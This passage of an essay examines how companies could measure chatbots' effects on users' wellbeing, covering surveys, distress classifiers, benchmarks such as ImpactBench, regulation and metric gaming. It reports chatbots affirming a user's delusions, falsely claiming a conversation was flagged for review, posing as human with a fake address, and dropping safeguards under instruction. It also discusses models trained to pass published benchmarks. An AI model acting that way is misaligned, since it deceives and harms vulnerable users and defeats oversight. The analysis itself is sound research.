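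A former director of engineering at Meta testified that executives focused on prevalence because it gave a distorted picture of safety. Meta disputes the value of the survey, which found that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. A Meta spokesperson replied that this figure came from users' accounts of their experiences, not from a review of posts. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition quoted by Claims Journal (2026).

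Mosseri has a point, because people misremember, differ in what they call bullying, and may be more likely to answer if something bad has happened to them. But prevalence depends just as much on what the company's rules ban. In a 2026 trial in New Mexico, a Meta data scientist testified that banned content makes up 0.35% of what teenagers see on Instagram (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram*). At that rate, a teenager who sees 100 posts a day would see about one banned post every three days.

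A chatbot company could ask users whether, in the past week, the chatbot gave them advice they regretted following, made it hard to end a conversation, or repeatedly failed to understand them. People differ less in how they answer questions about events than in how they use a five-point scale, so such questions reduce the need for anchoring vignettes.

Surveys are slow, however. In a Meta timetable published by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, the Instagram survey went out on 30 June and the analysis was still under way in September, whereas an A/B test can be over in a week. The survey also reached only people who still used Instagram. According to CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, many users who had bad experiences said they closed the app, including 41.9% of those who saw self-harm content. Some may never have reopened it. A chatbot survey would also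 miss people who believe a false claim the chatbot made, because they would not know that anything was wrong.

### Looking for distress in conversations

A company can find some of these people by reading what the chatbot wrote to them. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks over several weeks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed Brooks's transcripts, which run to over a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

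Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI had built with MIT and released publicly. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. Neither label is alarming by itself, since a chatbot may reasonably agree with nearly everything a cook writes about a recipe. A useful alarm would need to compare these rates with those in ordinary conversations and look for a pattern that lasts for days.

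It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Brooks also tried to report the problem. ChatGPT told him it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. When he wrote to OpenAI's support team, they encouraged him in one generic reply to give a thumbs-down to any incorrect or problematic response. If he had, his month of delusion would have appeared in OpenAI's data as a few disliked messages.

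Detecting users at risk does little good if nobody responds. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI. According to a summary of their complaint by the commentator objectioneverything, OpenAI's system flagged many of his messages, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. His use meanwhile rose from a few dozen chats a day to a few hundred, which an engagement metric would have counted as growth.

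Human review is expensive at ChatGPT's scale. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, they would need 200,000 hours a week, which is the work of 5,000 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

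Classifiers would also miss people whose messages don't sound distressed. The woman who is up at four in the morning planning to sell her house may write like any excited entrepreneur. They would miss people who stop writing too, since there are no new messages to classify.

### Benchmarks for effects on people

A benchmark runs a model through fixed tests before release, so it can catch a problem before it reaches users. HumaneBench scores replies against eight principles, including respect for users' attention, healthy relationships and long-term wellbeing, according to Built In. Its designers gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that most models became harmful when instructed to disregard users' wellbeing, and that only four kept their safeguards intact under pressure.

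MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a far larger project with 809 metrics. Each metric covers one behaviour, such as recommending professional support or using pet names, and classes it as good or bad. A model plays a teenager or an adult in a multi-turn conversation, and a judge model decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models on six scenarios per metric produced 48,540 conversations.

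The models showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time but avoided the bad ones only 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they avoided soliciting further engagement in only 1.7% of cases. Some failures appeared only after several turns. For example, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but later wrote the whole essay, a failure that a thumbs-up on the essay would reward.

One kind of validation checks whether the judge correctly identifies the behaviour. For ImpactBench, the majority view of an outside panel of experts matched the judge in 83.3% of cases. But the experts often disagreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, depending on the metric, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bentley describes a similar check that compares VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to suicide risk, with human experts' safety ratings.

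It also matters whether the behaviour a benchmark measures predicts how users fare. ImpactBench describes its metrics as behavioural proxies and calls linking them to real outcomes an essential next step. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows why that link is uncertain. Their relationship-seeking chatbots would probably fail several ImpactBench metrics, yet after a month users' emotional health was no worse than that of people given the colder versions. A more direct test would randomly assign people to models with different benchmark scores and check whether the scores predicted wellbeing months later.

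Until someone runs such a test, benchmarks are best for finding specific faults. They also have the weaknesses of simulated users, who resembled some groups of real customers better than others in the shopping experiments.

### Research with the people affected

A panel of people whom researchers contact directly can include those who have stopped using a product. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered Zhang and colleagues a year after their first survey, 108 no longer used chatbots at all. A survey inside the app would have missed them. However, only 37.1% of the original participants returned. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why the others didn't return.

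People can also help decide what to measure, as people who stutter did when they told researchers which kind of transcript they wanted. ImpactBench lets people with lived experience of a problem propose metrics even if they have no technical training, although the project still reviews their proposals.

Sometimes the people affected ask for access to data rather than a place on a panel. The journalist Laura Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT before her death in February 2025. Reiley has urged OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died, as Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. This research would cover people no survey could reach, but they can't consent to it, and some may have told a chatbot things they were hiding from their families.

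Small groups of volunteers can't show how common a problem is, and they tend to include people with time, confidence and a working device. They are most useful for finding questions to study in a larger survey or experiment.

### What OpenAI measured in 2026

OpenAI described a system that writes short safety summaries so that ChatGPT can consider worrying signs from earlier in a conversation or from previous ones. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the summaries improved the company's measure of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the added context.

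These tests measure the model's replies, the quality of its notes and users' approval, but not how anyone fared later. In its study of disempowerment, Anthropic went further and looked for signs of regret, but only in its chat logs. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

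Outsiders cannot easily check such results. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI's earlier estimates of users in crisis because the company did not describe its method in detail, explain why it had left out problems such as substance abuse, or commit to regular updates.

### What the law requires

Regulators have begun to ask for evidence, but mostly about safeguards.

| | What companies must provide | Groups singled out |
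|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study | Seven companies must explain how they measure, test and monitor negative impacts | Children and teenagers |
| California's SB 243 | From July 2027, a yearly count of crisis referrals and a description of protocols | Known minors, for extra safeguards only |
| EU Digital Services Act | From January 2027, ChatGPT's maker must assess risks that include harm to mental wellbeing | Minors |

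The FTC voted 3–0 in September 2025 to order the seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. The law firm Loeb & Loeb lists the questions, which also cover how companies make money from engagement. The resulting report was still forthcoming in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026), and does not appear to have come out by early December. The study could reveal what companies measure, but it doesn't require them to measure anything new.

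Two US senators, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), asked the FTC to look at older adults at risk as well. They described a companion chatbot that repeatedly assured a man impaired by a stroke that it was a real person and gave him a fake address for a meeting. The FTC is separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported in September.

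*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which is already law, requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and, by default, to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Companies must report each year how many referrals they made, but not how many people needed one, got one that worked in their country, or were safer afterwards. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in trouble or that the company got better at noticing them. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't specify which methods qualify, as the Daily Journal points out. An earlier draft would have required independent audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive use, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final text does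 neither.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring evidence about welfare. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) gives OpenAI four months to comply. OpenAI must then assess risks every year, including serious harm to mental wellbeing and effects on minors, submit to independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) calls this the law's most demanding compliance regime. OpenAI might still try to meet it with benchmarks and classifiers, without following any users over time. The rules also cover risks but not benefits, and smaller companion apps fall below the threshold.

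### Does measuring welfare invite paternalism?

A company that measures loneliness may then try to reduce it. It could end the widower's evening conversations because it thinks he would be better off having dinner with his sister. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against blanket bans, content restrictions and age checks that cut children off from useful tools.

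But a company can measure an effect without overriding users' choices. It could tell users that people who took two weeks off felt less lonely, and let them decide. Ambrose favours targeted safeguards against documented harms, but those harms have to be documented first. A company that optimises for return visits already influences how people spend their evenings, without checking whether they are better off.

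The objection still has force when outcomes conflict. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, going without AI reduced loneliness but did not improve mood, and many people would accept slightly more loneliness in exchange for a useful tool. One answer is to ask users at the start what they want from the product and later whether they got it. This lets them weigh the outcomes themselves, though it won't help people who have stopped hoping for much.

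### Can a company find vulnerable groups without exposing them?

To check how a product affects people with psychosis, a company has to know who has psychosis, and a record of that could later harm them. OpenAI's safety summaries raise this problem because a factual error in one could carry over into the user's later conversations. Records can also last longer than a company's promises about them. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a bidder offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories, on condition that the records could be transferred without asking users for consent again.

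Outside researchers can reduce the risk by recruiting volunteers who disclose a condition and by keeping those records away from the company. Another method, randomised response, lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing much about themselves. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says yes if it lands tails. Then

share who say yes = ½ + ½ × true share

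Suppose each respondent privately flips a coin, then says yes on heads and answers truthfully on tails. If 51% say yes, the true share is about 2%, but nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true. For a problem that affects 2% of users, this survey needs about 50 times as many people as a direct question to be as precise. A company with hundreds of millions of users can survey that many people, but a start-up can't.

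Some people will refuse to take part even when these methods are used. A company should report how many refused, so readers can see how far the results might be wrong.

### What happens when a new measure becomes a target?

Any of these measures could fail as heart reactions did at Meta, where training heavily on them produced a chatbot that signed off with love. A company could raise its count of crisis referrals by giving a helpline number to anyone who mentions a bad day. ImpactBench publishes its scenarios and transcripts, so a developer could train a model to avoid pet names, and the model could still prolong conversations in other ways.

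Some of the problem arises without any cheating. If a company picks the best-scoring of many versions, it will partly be picking lucky errors. When true effects and errors follow bell curves,

expected true gain = measured gain × variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

If the two variances are equal, only half of the winner's apparent gain is likely to be real. Testing the winner again on new people removes this bias.

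Deliberate gaming requires other precautions. A company can keep its welfare measure out of training and use it only to check finished models. Outsiders can choose some of the questions after the model is final. Researchers can also specify their outcomes in advance, so that nobody can search through the results for a flattering one. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) does this for the French trial.

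The measures also differ in how hard they are to game. A developer can pass a benchmark by changing a model's wording in an afternoon. But it can change how many dinners people eat alone over a month only by affecting their lives or by influencing who answers the survey. An independent organisation should therefore choose the sample and follow up with the people who leave.
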